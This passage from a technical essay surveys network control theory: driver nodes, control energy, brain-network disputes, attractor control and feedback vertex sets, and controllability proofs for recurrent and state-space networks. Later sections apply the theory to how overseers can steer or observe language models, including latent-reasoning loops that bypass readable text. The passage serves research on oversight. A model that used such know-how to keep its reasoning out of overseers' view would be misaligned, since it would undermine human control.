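The calculation fails because it inverts W, and rounding errors grow with W's *condition number*, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. With ordinary 16-digit arithmetic and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the calculation works only up to a condition number of about 10¹⁰. Removing drivers raises that number exponentially, while each extra digit of precision raises the limit only tenfold. Sun and Motter conclude that, in general, more precision cannot restore control. Software can calculate with hundreds of digits, so the arithmetic alone does not rule out control. But the controller would also have to know the connection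 strengths and deliver the input with the same accuracy, which no physical device could do.

Having few drivers can also force the state to take a long detour to a nearby target. In the system x₁′ = x₁ + u, x₂′ = x₁, for example, x₂ rises as long as x₁ is positive. If x₁ starts at 1, the controller can lower x₂ slightly and leave x₁ unchanged only by pushing x₁ below zero and bringing it back to 1, so the state travels at least two units however close the target is. Sun and Motter proved that such detours exist from almost every state when at least one node has no signal of its own. In their 100-node networks with 15 drivers, the average path to a target 0.01 away was about 100,000 units long. Paths this long are a serious problem for nonlinear systems because a linear approximation holds only near the state at which it was made.

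Adding drivers reduces the effort of control by shortening the chains that signals have to travel. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2015) examined 18 real networks from the 2011 driver counts and found that 15 were practically uncontrollable with the minimum set of drivers, while 17 were controllable with additional drivers. It attributed most of the effort to the longest chain between a driver and a node it must reach. Networks that need few drivers tend to have long chains, so those that look easiest by driver count can take the most effort to control. In the ten-node chain above, a second signal at the sixth node would cut the highest effort from 10¹⁸ to 10⁸.

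*Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues, 2015) estimates how the energy needed to control a network grows with its number of nodes, N. In the direction that takes the most energy, it grows as e^N with one driver and as e^(N/M) with M drivers. If every node has its own signal, it usually grows more slowly than N. Leaving out constant factors, the energy for a network of 100 nodes would be about 10⁴³ with one driver and about 22,000 with ten. The same formulas describe the squared error when an observer estimates the state from noisy sensors, so with only a few sensors, some directions can be practically impossible to estimate. These are approximations checked on model and real networks, but Pasqualetti and colleagues proved a related result, that in a stable network with symmetric connections, the worst-case energy stays bounded only if the number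 of drivers grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

Controlling only part of the state can take far less energy. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) found that the energy falls exponentially as the number of target nodes decreases. In the chain, controlling only the second node takes an energy of 100, whether the chain has three nodes or three hundred.

### The dispute over brain networks

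Neuroscientists have applied these measures to the human brain, which doctors already try to steer with electrical and magnetic stimulation. In *Controllability Of Brain Networks*, Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2014) scanned eight adults three times each and divided each brain into 234 regions. They measured the strength of each connection by the estimated number of nerve-fibre paths between the two regions, then calculated W for each region as the only driver. W's smallest eigenvalue averaged 2.5 × 10⁻²³, while its largest was always at least 1. They concluded that a single region can control the brain in theory, but that doing so is extremely hard in practice.

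They also gave each region two scores. *Average controllability* is roughly the sum of W's eigenvalues, and they interpreted a high score as the ability to move the brain into many easily reached states. *Modal controllability* is high for regions that take part in quickly fading patterns of activity, and they interpreted a high score as the ability to move the brain into states that are difficult to reach. Regions with many connections tended to have high average controllability (a correlation of 0.91) and low modal controllability (−0.99). High average scores were common in the default mode system, which is active at rest, and high modal scores were common in systems associated with cognitive control. Gu and colleagues suggested that wiring gives these systems different roles in moving the brain between states.

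Tu, Rocha and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability* (2017), using four public datasets with between 66 and 264 regions. They could not distinguish the smallest eigenvalue from zero, and noted that its standard deviation in the original study was larger than its mean. By their calculation, controlling the brain takes 16% to 25% of its regions, whether or not the best-connected ones are chosen first. When they rewired the networks at random, both scores kept the same relationship to the number of connections, which suggests that they reveal little about the brain's particular wiring.

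*Brain Controllability* (Suweis, Tu and colleagues, 2019) quotes a reply by Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett as conceding that numerical tests of controllability are typically ill-conditioned. The reply also cited a new method that showed one brain network to be controllable from one region, and presented random networks whose scores differed clearly from those of brains. Suweis and colleagues answered that nobody had tried the new method on all regions and datasets. They attributed the difference in scores to how the reply had assigned connection strengths to the random networks, and found no significant difference in their own comparison, which kept the brain's measured strengths.

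This kind of computation could not have settled whether the smallest eigenvalue is zero, because 10⁻²³ is far too small for 16-digit arithmetic to resolve beside an eigenvalue of 1. The answer also matters little in practice, because a true value of 10⁻²³ would mean that the hardest target to reach takes an energy of 10²³. The criticism of the two scores is more damaging, because a score that has a correlation of −0.99 with the number of connections adds almost nothing to a simple count of them. Pasqualetti and colleagues had themselves warned in 2013 that selecting drivers by the sum of W's eigenvalues often leads to poor choices for the targets that take the most energy to reach.

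Later work has not shown the scores to be a reliable guide to treatment. *A new perspective on brain stimulation interventions* (2025) reports that average controllability rose with the number of connections in three of five groups of subjects when the model had 100 regions, but fell as connections increased when the model had 400. According to *Controlling target brain regions by optimal selection of input nodes*, researchers have had limited success using the framework to predict the effects of stimulation. *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks* proposes controlling a few broad features of brain activity instead of the full state, for which the worst-case measure is unreliable when there are few drivers.

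### What carries over to artificial networks

The figure of 16% to 25% comes from linear models with symmetric connections, so it does not transfer to language models. The formula for the minimum input still applies, at least for small changes. If an overseer adds a small vector d to the activations at one layer, the output changes by approximately Jd, where J is a matrix of sensitivities. The smallest edit that produces a desired change y has squared size yᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹y, which is the earlier expression with JJᵀ in place of W. In any architecture, therefore, moving the output in a direction that responds only weakly to the activations requires a large edit.

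Architectures can differ in which directions are weak. If Mamba-2's fading factor αₜ stayed at 0.9, the contribution of a token 50 steps back would shrink to about 0.5%, and that token's input would have to be almost 200 times as large to match the effect of a recent one. The model can avoid this by setting αₜ close to 1. A transformer's stored keys and values do not fade, though attention may give them little weight.

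The advantage of using many drivers also applies to language models, but it depends on access to the model's internals. Each additional driver in a brain may require another electrode, whereas a language model's operator can edit thousands of activations at several layers with a few lines of code. A user with only a chat window cannot do this. Operators also know the model's weights exactly, while brain researchers do not know the exact strengths of a brain's connections. But many models run in 16-bit number formats with only two or three significant digits, so rounding can erase very small effects.

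The effort of steering a model lies in finding an input that works, the space that input takes up in the context, and the loss of output quality under strong edits. Electricity use doesn't capture this effort, since adding a vector of length 100 to a model's activations takes no more electricity than adding one of length 1. Users also can't scale up a prompt to make it stronger, because each token has a fixed vector and they can only choose different tokens or more of them. Control theory can represent some of this effort. Liu and Barabási give a general form of control effort in which each direction of input has its own weight, so an overseer could assign a large weight to edits that damage the model's other abilities. Those weights have to come from experiments on the trained model because nobody can read them off the architecture.

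The minimum-energy input is also fixed in advance, and Liu and Barabási note that engineers rarely use it because it is very sensitive to noise. They prefer feedback, which corrects the input as the system responds. An overseer can do the same by reading each reply before writing the next prompt. Feedback reduces the need for a perfect model of the system, but it does not strengthen a weak connection, so the tenth node of the chain would still need a pulse of 10⁹. A nonlinear system may allow a route around the weak connection. Sun and Motter point out that some nonlinear systems are fully controllable even though their linear approximations are not, so a high energy in the linear formula does not rule out a route that needs less.

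## What nonlinearity and feedback loops change

Drivers control cars well, although the linear approximation of a car fails Kalman's test. Liu and Barabási describe a car by four state variables: the two coordinates of its front axle, the direction it points, and the angle of its front wheels. The driver has two inputs, how fast to steer the front wheels and how fast to drive. For a parked car with straight wheels, the linear approximation contains only two motions, rolling forwards or backwards and steering the front wheels. Neither moves the car sideways or points it in a new direction, so the approximation implies that no input can.

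A driver gets around this by turning the wheels, driving forward, straightening the wheels and reversing, in that order. If the wheels turn by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and each drive covers a tenth of the distance between the axles, the car ends up about a hundredth of that distance to the side and slightly rotated. A longer sequence can shift the car sideways without rotating it, but with moves of the same size, the shift is only about a thousandth of the distance between the axles. The linear test therefore wrongly rules out sideways motion, which is possible but slow.

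### Why no single test exists

A nonlinear system follows a rule of the form x′ = f(x, u), where f can be almost any function. Mathematicians find the extra directions available to a car by calculating *Lie brackets*, which measure how much the result of two motions depends on their order. But *Control and controllability of nonlinear dynamical networks* (2015) says this method may be difficult to apply to complex networks. Liu and Barabási doubt that a general theory of nonlinear controllability is feasible. For some classes of system, determining controllability is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the system's size.

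An equilibrium is a state in which the undisturbed system stays put. If the linear approximation at an equilibrium passes Kalman's test, the nonlinear system is controllable in some neighbourhood of that state. When the approximation fails the test, as it does for the car, the nonlinear system may or may not be controllable there.

Away from an equilibrium, passing the test guarantees nothing either. Sun, Cornelius and colleagues (2011), in *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"*, give an example with two nodes, where the signal enters only node 1. With one choice of connection strength, node 2 follows

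x₂′ = ½(x₁² + x₂²).

Squares are never negative, so no signal can lower x₂. Near the state (1, 1), however, the linear approximation is x₂′ ≈ 1 + (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1), which passes Kalman's test. If the controller moves x₁ to −1 while x₂ is still 1, the approximation predicts that x₂ will fall at a rate of 1, but x₂ actually rises at that rate because (−1)² equals 1². The approximation predicts a fall only after x₁ has moved too far from 1 for the approximation to hold.

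Since controllability is hard to establish, researchers often settle for *accessibility*. A system is accessible if the states it can reach fill a region with as many dimensions as the state space, instead of lying on a surface with fewer dimensions. The two-node system is accessible even though x₂ can only increase, because the signal can vary both nodes independently.

### Are nonlinear networks easier to control?

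In 2011 Wang, Lai and colleagues claimed that a single driver node, placed anywhere, can fully control any network with two-way connections and one variable per node. They concluded that nonlinear networks are more controllable than linear ones. The two-node example refutes the first claim, because its connections run both ways but one driver cannot fully control it.

Sun and colleagues also rejected the reasoning behind the comparison. Nonlinear networks of this kind cannot need fewer drivers than linear ones to reach any given state, because a linear network with two-way connections also needs only one driver when its nodes fade at different rates. But they agreed that nonlinear networks can be easier to control if control includes keeping the system at its target. Holding a network in an arbitrary state generally requires direct control of all its nodes. A network stays in a stable state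 without control, and a nonlinear network can have many stable states, while a linear one has at most one, apart from exceptional cases.

Nonlinear networks do well on a third measure, accessibility. *Structural accessibility and structural observability of nonlinear networked systems* (Angulo, Aparicio and Moog, 2018) proves that almost all nonlinear systems with a given wiring are accessible if and only if every node can be reached by a path from some signal. Dilations, the groups of nodes that outnumber the nodes and signals feeding them, no longer matter.

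The star in which node 1 feeds nodes 2 and 3 shows why. If both respond linearly, they move in a fixed proportion. Sun and colleagues give a version in which node 2 changes at the rate x₁ and node 3 at the rate x₁³. Holding x₁ at 2 for half a unit of time raises node 2 by 1 and node 3 by 4. Holding it at −1 for one unit then lowers each by 1. Ignoring the brief moments when x₁ changes, node 2 is back where it started and node 3 is 3 higher.

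By this measure, the 4–2–4 network from the discussion of wiring needs signals only at its four first-layer nodes, whereas the linear count without self-loops gives six drivers. One shared signal is enough if the nodes respond to it nonlinearly, but a linear network in which every node has a different self-loop does at least as well. Accessibility is also a weak property, since even the node that can only go up has it. Whether nonlinearity helps therefore depends on whether the goal is to reach every state, reach a region of states, or stay in a particular state.

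### Attractors as targets

An *attractor* is a long-run pattern of behaviour that a system settles into from many starting points. It may be a steady state, a repeating cycle or something more irregular. The starting points that lead to it form its *basin of attraction*. To move a system to an attractor, a controller only has to push it into the right basin, and the system's own dynamics then carry it to the attractor.

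Motter (2015) argues in *Networkcontrology* that moving a system between its attractors is usually a more sensible goal than full control. Most arbitrary states lie outside the range in which a real network can function, so nobody needs to reach them. In models of gene regulation, attractors correspond to cell types, and turning one type into another means moving between attractors. Attractor control is weaker than full control because it can reach only the attractors a system already has. It is more useful in one respect, because the system stays at a stable attractor after the controller stops.

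Two genes that suppress each other make a simple switch. Let x and y be their activities, with

x′ = 2.5/(1 + y²) − x and y′ = 2.5/(1 + x²) − y.

Two genes have activities x and y. Each activity fades over time and builds up more slowly when the other gene is active. The pair has two stable states, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), each with one gene high and the other low. The line x = y separates the two states' basins of attraction and contains an unstable equilibrium at about (1.1, 1.1).

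Suppose the pair is at (2, 0.5), and the controller forces x down to 0.5 and holds it there. The second equation becomes y′ = 2 − y, so y moves towards 2 from any starting value. Starting from 0.5, it reaches about 1.45 after one unit of time. If the controller then releases x, y is larger than x, and the pair settles at (0.5, 2) without the controller ever acting on y directly.

The same controller can bring the pair to (2, 2) but cannot keep it there. If the controller holds x at 0, y rises past 2 after about 1.4 units of time, and the controller can then set x to 2. After that, y falls towards 0.5 because a high x suppresses it.

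### Feedback vertex sets

The switch has two stable states because x and y form a loop, each acting on the other. Bernold Fiedler, Atsushi Mochizuki and colleagues generalised this observation in 2013. A *feedback vertex set* is a set of nodes whose removal leaves a network with no loops. In the switch, either gene alone is such a set.

Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016), in *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, set out the theorem and extended it. Each node follows

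xᵢ′ = Fᵢ(xᵢ, inputs to i, t),

where the inputs are the states of the nodes with connections into node i. The functions Fᵢ must be smooth and keep all states within bounds. Each node must also decay, meaning that a higher value of xᵢ lowers its own rate of change when the inputs stay the same. If a node reinforces itself instead, that effect counts as a loop. Under these conditions, a set J of nodes is a feedback vertex set if and only if the following holds for every permitted choice of the functions: whenever two histories of the system come to agree on J, they come to agree on all the other nodes too.

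A feedback vertex set J is sufficient because removing it leaves a network with no loops. At least one of the remaining nodes therefore receives input only from J, or from nothing. This node eventually receives the same input in both histories, and decay removes whatever difference remains. The nodes it feeds then receive the same input too, and the agreement spreads through the network. But if J misses a loop, some choice of functions turns that loop into a switch, which can stay in different positions in the two histories.

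This means that forcing the nodes in J to behave as they do on a chosen attractor brings the whole network to that attractor. The controller has to know how those nodes behave on that attractor, but doesn't need the equations for the rest of the network. The theorem also implies that an observer can tell all the attractors apart by watching only J, because two attractors that behave the same on J are the same everywhere.

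Liu and Barabási describe a test on a 21-variable model of the daily rhythm in mice. The model has two stable cycles, and seven of its variables form a feedback vertex set. When researchers forced these seven to follow the second cycle, the other 14 quickly switched from the first cycle to the second.

Zañudo and colleagues changed the treatment of *source nodes*, which have no incoming connections. The original theory assumes that these nodes settle to a unique behaviour by themselves and so need no control. But a source node may represent an outside condition, such as a chemical signal from another cell, that keeps whatever value it has and affects which attractors exist. The controller must then control the source nodes as well as the feedback vertex set. In the 4–2–4 network, which has no loops, controlling the four first-layer nodes is enough.

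The guarantee covers every system with the given wiring, so a particular system may need fewer nodes. Five of the seven variables were enough in the mouse model. In a model of how fruit-fly embryos form segments, the full set had 52 nodes, but holding 16 of them was enough. However, the theorem assumes that the controller can override a node completely, and finding a physical signal that does this is a separate problem.

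### Which real networks have many loops

Zañudo and colleagues applied the method to many of the networks used in the 2011 driver counts, and the ranking nearly reversed. The table gives the share of nodes each method requires. The linear counts leave out self-loops.

| Network | Nodes | Drivers for full linear control | Nodes to hold for attractor control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation | 4,441 | 96.5% | 0.9% |
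| *E. coli* gene regulation | 1,550 | 89.1% | 9.5% |
| Grassland food web | 88 | 52.3% | 1.1% |
| *C. elegans* neurons | 297 | 16.5% | 36.7% |
| Contacts at a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% | 87.0% |

Gene networks have few loops but many nodes that share a regulator. A linear controller needs separate signals to move those nodes independently, whereas attractor control lets them follow their regulator. In the company, almost everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, so a linear controller can send one signal through all the connections. Attractor control has to break every loop, which means holding the states of most of the people fixed.

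The number of connections at each node (its degree) explains much less about attractor control than about linear drivers. In a mobile-phone network of 36,595 users, attractor control requires holding 46.8% of the nodes. Shuffling the connections while keeping every node's degree reduced this to 18.4%. The real network had about 35,000 pairs of users connected in both directions, compared with about nine in the shuffled versions. Shuffles that preserved the loops gave almost the same result as the real network.

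Zañudo and colleagues regard the low figures for biological networks as consistent with cell reprogramming experiments. This supports attractor control as a description of what biologists do in those experiments. The linear counts can still be correct, because the two columns measure different kinds of control and overriding a node is a stronger intervention than adding a signal to it. The percentages for large networks are close estimates, because finding the smallest feedback vertex set is NP-hard.

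### Do linear methods pick out the right nodes?

Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, compared linear and nonlinear control node by node. They used networks of plants and the insects and birds that pollinate them, in which each side benefits the other. In their model, all the populations collapse if the average benefit γ falls below a critical value, and raising γ again does not bring them back. But if a manager keeps one pollinator species at a fixed abundance, the whole network recovers once γ is high enough. The value γᵢ at which this happens depends on the species i that the manager chose. Jiang and Lai defined that species' importance for nonlinear control as

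(γ_max − γᵢ)/(γ_max − γ_min),

where γ_max and γ_min are the highest and lowest recovery points of any pollinator. A species scores 1 if holding it brings about the earliest recovery and 0 if it brings about the latest.

For linear control, the researchers treated the same network as if it followed x′ = Ax + Bu and looked for the smallest sets of driver nodes that could control it. Because one network had about 10¹² such sets, they drew 1,000 at random and defined a node's linear importance as the share of those 1,000 that contained it.

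The two scores were negatively correlated in most of the 43 real networks. Well-connected pollinators tended to be best at restoring the network, while poorly connected ones appeared most often in driver sets. Only one network, with six pollinators, had a strong positive correlation. The scores also differed in two parts of the yeast gene network, with 60 and 81 genes. In the larger part, holding certain genes restored nothing, yet each of those genes appeared in more than 80% of the driver sets.

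These results are a good reason not to choose intervention targets by how often they appear in driver sets. They are weaker evidence for the irrelevance claimed in the title. A node often needs its own signal because nothing else in the network can move it independently, but this does not mean it has much influence on other nodes. The nonlinear score also measures success at only one task, recovery from collapse, in one family of models.

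The best-known success of linear methods concerns the worm *C. elegans*. A 2017 study by Yan, Vértes and others calculated how removing single neurons would affect control of the worm's movement, as Angulo and colleagues recount. Removing a neuron called PDB creates a dilation, which in a linear system means the controller can no longer produce some directions of movement. Experiments then confirmed that worms without PDB were less able to move.

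Jiang and Lai dispute that this success is due to linear theory. By their count, full control of the worm's 282 neurons and 97 muscle cells requires 101 driver nodes, more than its 86 sensory neurons could provide. Muscle cells also appeared in driver sets almost twice as often as neurons did, although signals run from neurons to muscles. Between a million and a hundred million paths of up to seven steps connect the sensory neurons to each motor neuron, so Jiang and Lai see no basis in the theory for singling one out.

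The first two objections mostly fail. The prediction concerned control of the worm's output, its movement, which is a much weaker requirement than full control of every cell. The number of paths is not decisive either, because many paths can pass through the same few cells. In the accessibility theory of Angulo and colleagues, however, a dilation does not limit control of a nonlinear network as long as a path still reaches every node. The prediction may have succeeded because the worm's nervous system behaves almost linearly during ordinary movement. But a single confirmed case cannot establish that linear methods work for switching between attractors.

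### Where the loops are in a language model

Applying these ideas to language models takes some interpretation. The theorem describes systems that change continuously, decay and run indefinitely, whereas a language model works in discrete steps, often picks tokens at random and eventually stops. But the location of a model's loops still indicates where an overseer could intervene to determine its behaviour.

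A single forward pass has no loops, because nothing returns to an earlier layer. The inputs are its only source nodes, and they determine every activation. *Structure-based approach can identify driver nodes in ensembles of biologically-inspired Boolean networks* (2023) draws on René Thomas's result that a system needs a feedback loop to have several stable states. A network without loops therefore has only one attractor for given inputs.

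Generating text creates a feedback loop, because each output becomes part of the model's next input. Architectures differ in what they feed back.

| Design | What passes around the loop |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | tokens |
| Diffusion language model | the draft |
| Recurrent network | tokens and the hidden state |
| Latent reasoning | a vector of activations |
| Recurrent depth | activations, several times before each token |

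In an ordinary transformer, the tokens act as the feedback vertex set. An operator who fixes the whole text, including the model's own earlier words, also fixes the activations. The key-value cache does not create another loop, because the operator can recompute it from the text. The loop passes through words that people can read and replace, unless the provider hides them.

A recurrent network has a second loop through its hidden state. Two copies that start in different hidden states may never converge, even if they receive identical tokens, just as the two genes can stay in either position under the same conditions. In Mamba-2, the old state fades. If the fading factor αₜ stays clearly below 1, two copies that receive the same tokens converge layer by layer, starting with the lowest, as in the argument for the theorem. If αₜ stays very close to 1, convergence can take more tokens than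 any real text contains.

In latent reasoning, the loop bypasses the text. A user with only a chat window can choose the question but cannot interrupt the loop, while an operator with access to the activations can replace the vector as it is fed back. Models with recurrent depth are similar, except that their hidden loop ends each time they emit a token.

Overriding a vector is also less certain than overriding a word. An operator can replace a word exactly, but would usually have to estimate which vector corresponds to the desired line of reasoning. Zañudo and colleagues' framework makes no prediction for an override that is close but not equal to the required value. They expect that a close match will generally bring the system into the right basin, but how close it must be depends on the system.

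## What has been proved about recurrent networks and their units

Control theory applies more naturally to recurrent networks than to a single forward pass, and mathematicians have proved exactly when certain simple recurrent networks are controllable or observable. These conditions depend on the weights and on the *activation function*, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

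### One signal into many saturating units

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. Sontag and Sussmann (1997), in *Complete Controllability of Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks of the form

x′ = tanh(Ax + Bu),

where A holds the weights between units, B holds the weights on the outside signals, and tanh acts on each unit separately. They proved that such a network is controllable for every matrix A, as long as B meets one condition. Sontag and Qiao, in *Further Results on Controllability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, restate it: every unit must receive some input, and no two units may have input weights that are equal or exactly opposite. With a single signal, all the input weights must be nonzero and differ in absolute value.

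Almost every matrix B qualifies, because failure again requires an exact coincidence, such as one weight being zero or two being equal.

One signal can be enough to steer two units separately, even with no connections between them. Let x₁′ = tanh(u) and x₂′ = tanh(2u), where u is the signal. If the units were linear, x₂ would always move twice as far as x₁. With tanh, a strong signal saturates both units, so they move at almost the same speed, while a weak signal still moves x₂ about twice as fast. Holding u at 3 for one unit of time raises both by about 1. Holding it at −0.1 for ten units then lowers x₁ by about 1 and x₂ by about 2, which leaves x₁ back about where it started and x₂ about 1 lower.

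The theorem also covers other activation functions that treat positive and negative sums symmetrically and level off quickly enough. Tanh qualifies because it approaches its limits exponentially fast, but arctan levels off too slowly for the proof to apply. Symmetry matters because a unit whose activation function is always positive, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), could only push its state variable upwards in this model.

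When B fails the condition, the network may still be controllable, but Sontag and Qiao proved that there will be nearby states it cannot move between without a detour. Suppose two units have the same input weight:

x₁′ = tanh(2x₁ + u) and x₂′ = tanh(x₂ + u).

Whenever 2x₁ is larger than x₂, the gap x₁ − x₂ grows, whatever the signal. To shrink the gap, the controller must first bring the state to where 2x₁ is smaller than x₂. This network is controllable because the two units act on themselves with different strengths, 2 and 1. If the strengths were equal, units that started in the same state would always remain in the same state as each other.

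A unit with no input of its own can be harder to control. In the network x₁′ = tanh(2x₁ + x₂), x₂′ = tanh(u), the signal reaches x₁ only through x₂. The linear version passes Kalman's test, but saturation keeps x₂ from changing faster than one unit per unit of time, and once 2x₁ + x₂ exceeds about 0.55, that sum keeps growing whatever the controller does. In a stack of recurrent layers, the text enters only the lowest layer directly, so the stack contains many such units and the 1997 theorem does not cover it as a whole.

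### Networks that run in steps

Recurrent language models update their state in steps, by a rule like x(t+1) = tanh(Ax(t) + Bu(t)). No network with this rule can reach every state, because after one step every entry lies between −1 and 1. Albertini and Dai Pra, in *Forward Accessibility for Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore studied accessibility, defined above, which requires only that the reachable states fill a region of full dimension. They showed that, for tanh units and almost all B, a network is accessible whenever the columns of A and B together span all n dimensions, where n is the number of units. If the columns span fewer, the next state depends on fewer than n numbers and lies on a surface of lower dimension.

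A linear network has to meet a stricter condition than a tanh network. If A is the identity matrix, so each unit feeds only itself, one signal can move the linear network only along a line, while the tanh network is accessible.

Nonlinear units can also make a network easier to observe, provided the observer chooses the inputs. In *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag (1992) assumed the same condition on B and outputs of the form y = Cx. They proved that the network is observable exactly when every change in the state alters the output or at least one unit's weighted sum, and every group of units that send signals only to one another includes at least one that directly affects the output.

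One example is a network of two tanh units with input weights 1 and 2, where each unit feeds only itself, with weight 1, and the output is the sum of their states. The starting states (0, 0) and (1, −1) both give an output of 0, which never changes without input. A single input of −1 changes the output to about −1.73 from the first state and −1.00 from the second. In a linear network, an input would not help distinguish the two states, because it adds the same amount to the output whatever the state. The theorem is therefore more useful to an overseer who can test a network than to one who can only watch it.

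### Inputs that stay constant

The signals in these theorems may change as often and as sharply as the controller likes. Some real inputs must stay constant, such as the current used in one form of electrical brain stimulation. In *On the control of recurrent neural networks using constant inputs*, Tamekue, Chen and Ching (2024) worked out what a constant input can do in networks whose units also decay. Over a short time, the states that a constant input can reach from a given start form an approximately flat set with as many dimensions as there are independent inputs. Full control then requires as many inputs as units, even if the network runs freely first and the constant input is switched on only at the end.

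The difference from Sontag and Sussmann's result arises because a controller restricted to constant signals chooses only one number per input, while a controller that can vary the signals can choose new values at every moment. An operator who adds the same vector to a model's activations at every token, and can adjust only its strength, also chooses only one number, so for a given text the activations the operator can produce lie on a curve.

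Even an input to every unit can fail to steer a network to a target state if the input has to stay constant. For example, in a linear system with two variables whose undisturbed state circles the origin, the effects of a constant input cancel over exactly one full circle, so a state that started at the origin ends there. An input that varies over time can bring the state to any target in the same time.

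Tamekue and colleagues simulated tanh networks with 128 units and drove between 1 and 128 of the units. Driving fewer units did not make the final state much less accurate, as long as the target was close to the set they had predicted. Their method needs smooth activation functions, so it doesn't work with the widely used ReLU unless a smooth approximation replaces it.

### Units that discard information

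A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. A Leaky-ReLU unit instead multiplies negative sums by a small number α, so its output determines the sum. Sun, Ching and colleagues (2026), in *On the Observability and Controllability of Leaky-ReLU Networks*, calculated how many nodes an observer must read to recover the starting state of a network of these units. The network runs in steps without outside input, its weights are positive, and at most K connections enter any node.

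Suppose nodes 2 and 3 feed node 1, with weights of 1, no constant terms and α = 0.1. An observer reads −0.2 at node 1 after one step, so the inputs to node 1 summed to −2. If the observer also knows that node 2 started at 1, node 3 must have started at −3. With ReLU, node 1 would show 0, and the observer would learn only that node 3 started at −1 or below.

Each such reading gives one equation and so determines one unknown. If K unread nodes feed a node whose values are known, the observer may have to read K − 1 of them to calculate the last. The observer also needs a sensor in every *top component*, a group of nodes that can all reach one another and send no connections outside the group. With n nodes and N top components, the number of nodes to read is at most

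N + ⌊(K − 1)(n − N)/K⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Sun and colleagues proved that this many readings are always enough and that some networks need all of them.

In the seven-node example, nodes 2 and 3 feed node 1, nodes 4 and 5 feed node 2, and nodes 6 and 7 feed node 4. K is 2 and node 1 is the only top component, so the formula gives 1 + 6/2 = 4, and reading nodes 1, 2, 4 and 6 is enough. For 1,001 nodes with K = 10 and N = 1, the formula gives 1 + 9 × 1,000/10 = 901.

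These high numbers come from the wiring. In the seven-node network, only nodes 1, 2 and 4 receive connections, so the network's state one step later depends on only three weighted sums. The observer has to read the other four dimensions at the start or lose them. In the worst case with 1,001 nodes, only 100 nodes receive connections, which leaves 901 dimensions to read. The observer would need just as many readings if these networks had linear units.

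For other networks within the same limit on connections, reading one node for n steps is enough to recover the whole starting state. In simulations, small random networks were much easier to observe than the worst case, but all needed at least two nodes. Recurrent layers in which every unit receives many connections are unlike the worst case, so 901 is not an estimate for them.

For control, Sun and colleagues let the controller overwrite chosen nodes with any value, and they reverse the direction of every connection. K then limits the connections leaving a node, and N counts the groups that receive no connections from outside. If node 1 feeds nodes 2 and 3, for example, the controller overwrites nodes 1 and 2. It first sets node 1 to the value that will bring node 3 to its target, and one step later it sets nodes 1 and 2 to their own targets. In the worst cases the controller again overwrites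 4 of 7 nodes and 901 of 1,001, and in the best case it overwrites one.

The bounds on reading apply to any activation function that never gives the same output for two different sums, including tanh. The bounds on control also require that the function can output any number. A tanh unit cannot output 5, so a controller can set it to 5 only by overwriting the unit itself.

ReLU fails the first requirement, and Sun and colleagues conclude that an observer must read all n nodes of a ReLU network with positive weights. Their proof starts every node far enough below zero that every sum is negative, so the next state is zero whatever the exact starting values. But a ReLU network never produces a negative state itself, so these starting states must be set from outside. If every node starts at zero or above, positive weights and non-negative constant terms keep every sum at zero or above, and ReLU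 discards nothing. Trained networks have weights of both signs, so their ReLU units do discard information, but the theorem does not show how much. In a transformer, skip connections also carry each block's input past its units, so what one unit discards may survive elsewhere.

### A state-space layer with fixed weights

In the simplest state-space layer, each coordinate of the state fades at its own rate and receives the same signal through its own weight:

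hᵢ(t+1) = λᵢhᵢ(t) + bᵢu(t).

The matrix A is diagonal, with the rates λ₁ to λ_N on its diagonal, so column k + 1 of Kalman's matrix has the entries bᵢλᵢᵏ. Its determinant is the product of all the input weights bᵢ and all the differences λⱼ − λᵢ for i < j. One signal can therefore control the layer exactly when every input weight is nonzero and no two rates are equal.

If a system has two coordinates with rates of 0.9 and 0.5 and input weights of 1, a controller can move it from zero to the state (1, 0) in two steps with inputs of 2.5 and −1.25. The first coordinate becomes 0.9 × 2.5 − 1.25 = 1, and the second becomes 0.5 × 2.5 − 1.25 = 0. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.89, the inputs have to be 100 and −89, which raises the control energy from about 8 to about 18,000. If the rates are equal, no inputs can move the system from zero to (1, 0).

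By the same calculation, if the output is a weighted sum of the coordinates, an observer can recover the state if and only if every output weight is nonzero and all the rates differ. *Observability conditions for neural state-space models* (Gracyk, 2025) uses the same type of matrix, a Vandermonde matrix, in an observability condition for Mamba.

### When the token sets the weights

Mamba computes its weights from the current token, so A and B change at every step. In the formula that Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, give for the state, each input enters through the weights of its own token, and the matrices of all later tokens then multiply it. The columns to test become

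Bₜ, AₜBₜ₋₁, AₜAₜ₋₁Bₜ₋₂, …,

and they depend on the text. A rank test on them gives an answer for one particular text instead of for the layer.

*GHOST* (2026) notes that all the rates within each Mamba-2 head (one of the parallel parts of a layer) are equal, which breaks the rule that rates must differ. Mamba-2 compensates by changing the direction of the push from token to token. But each token also sets how much of the old state survives, so a user cannot choose the push and the fading separately.

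Because no fixed test applies, researchers measure influence on actual text. *GHOST* scores the controllability of each part of the state by how much that part varies over data, and its observability by how strongly it affects the output. Mabrok and Zafari calculate how much each token affects all later states and outputs. In three Mamba models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, they found that recent tokens had much more influence than earlier ones, and that influence was strongest in the middle and later layers. These measurements describe the effects of typical text, so an unusual prompt might change parts of the state that typical text does not.

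### Questions that no algorithm can settle

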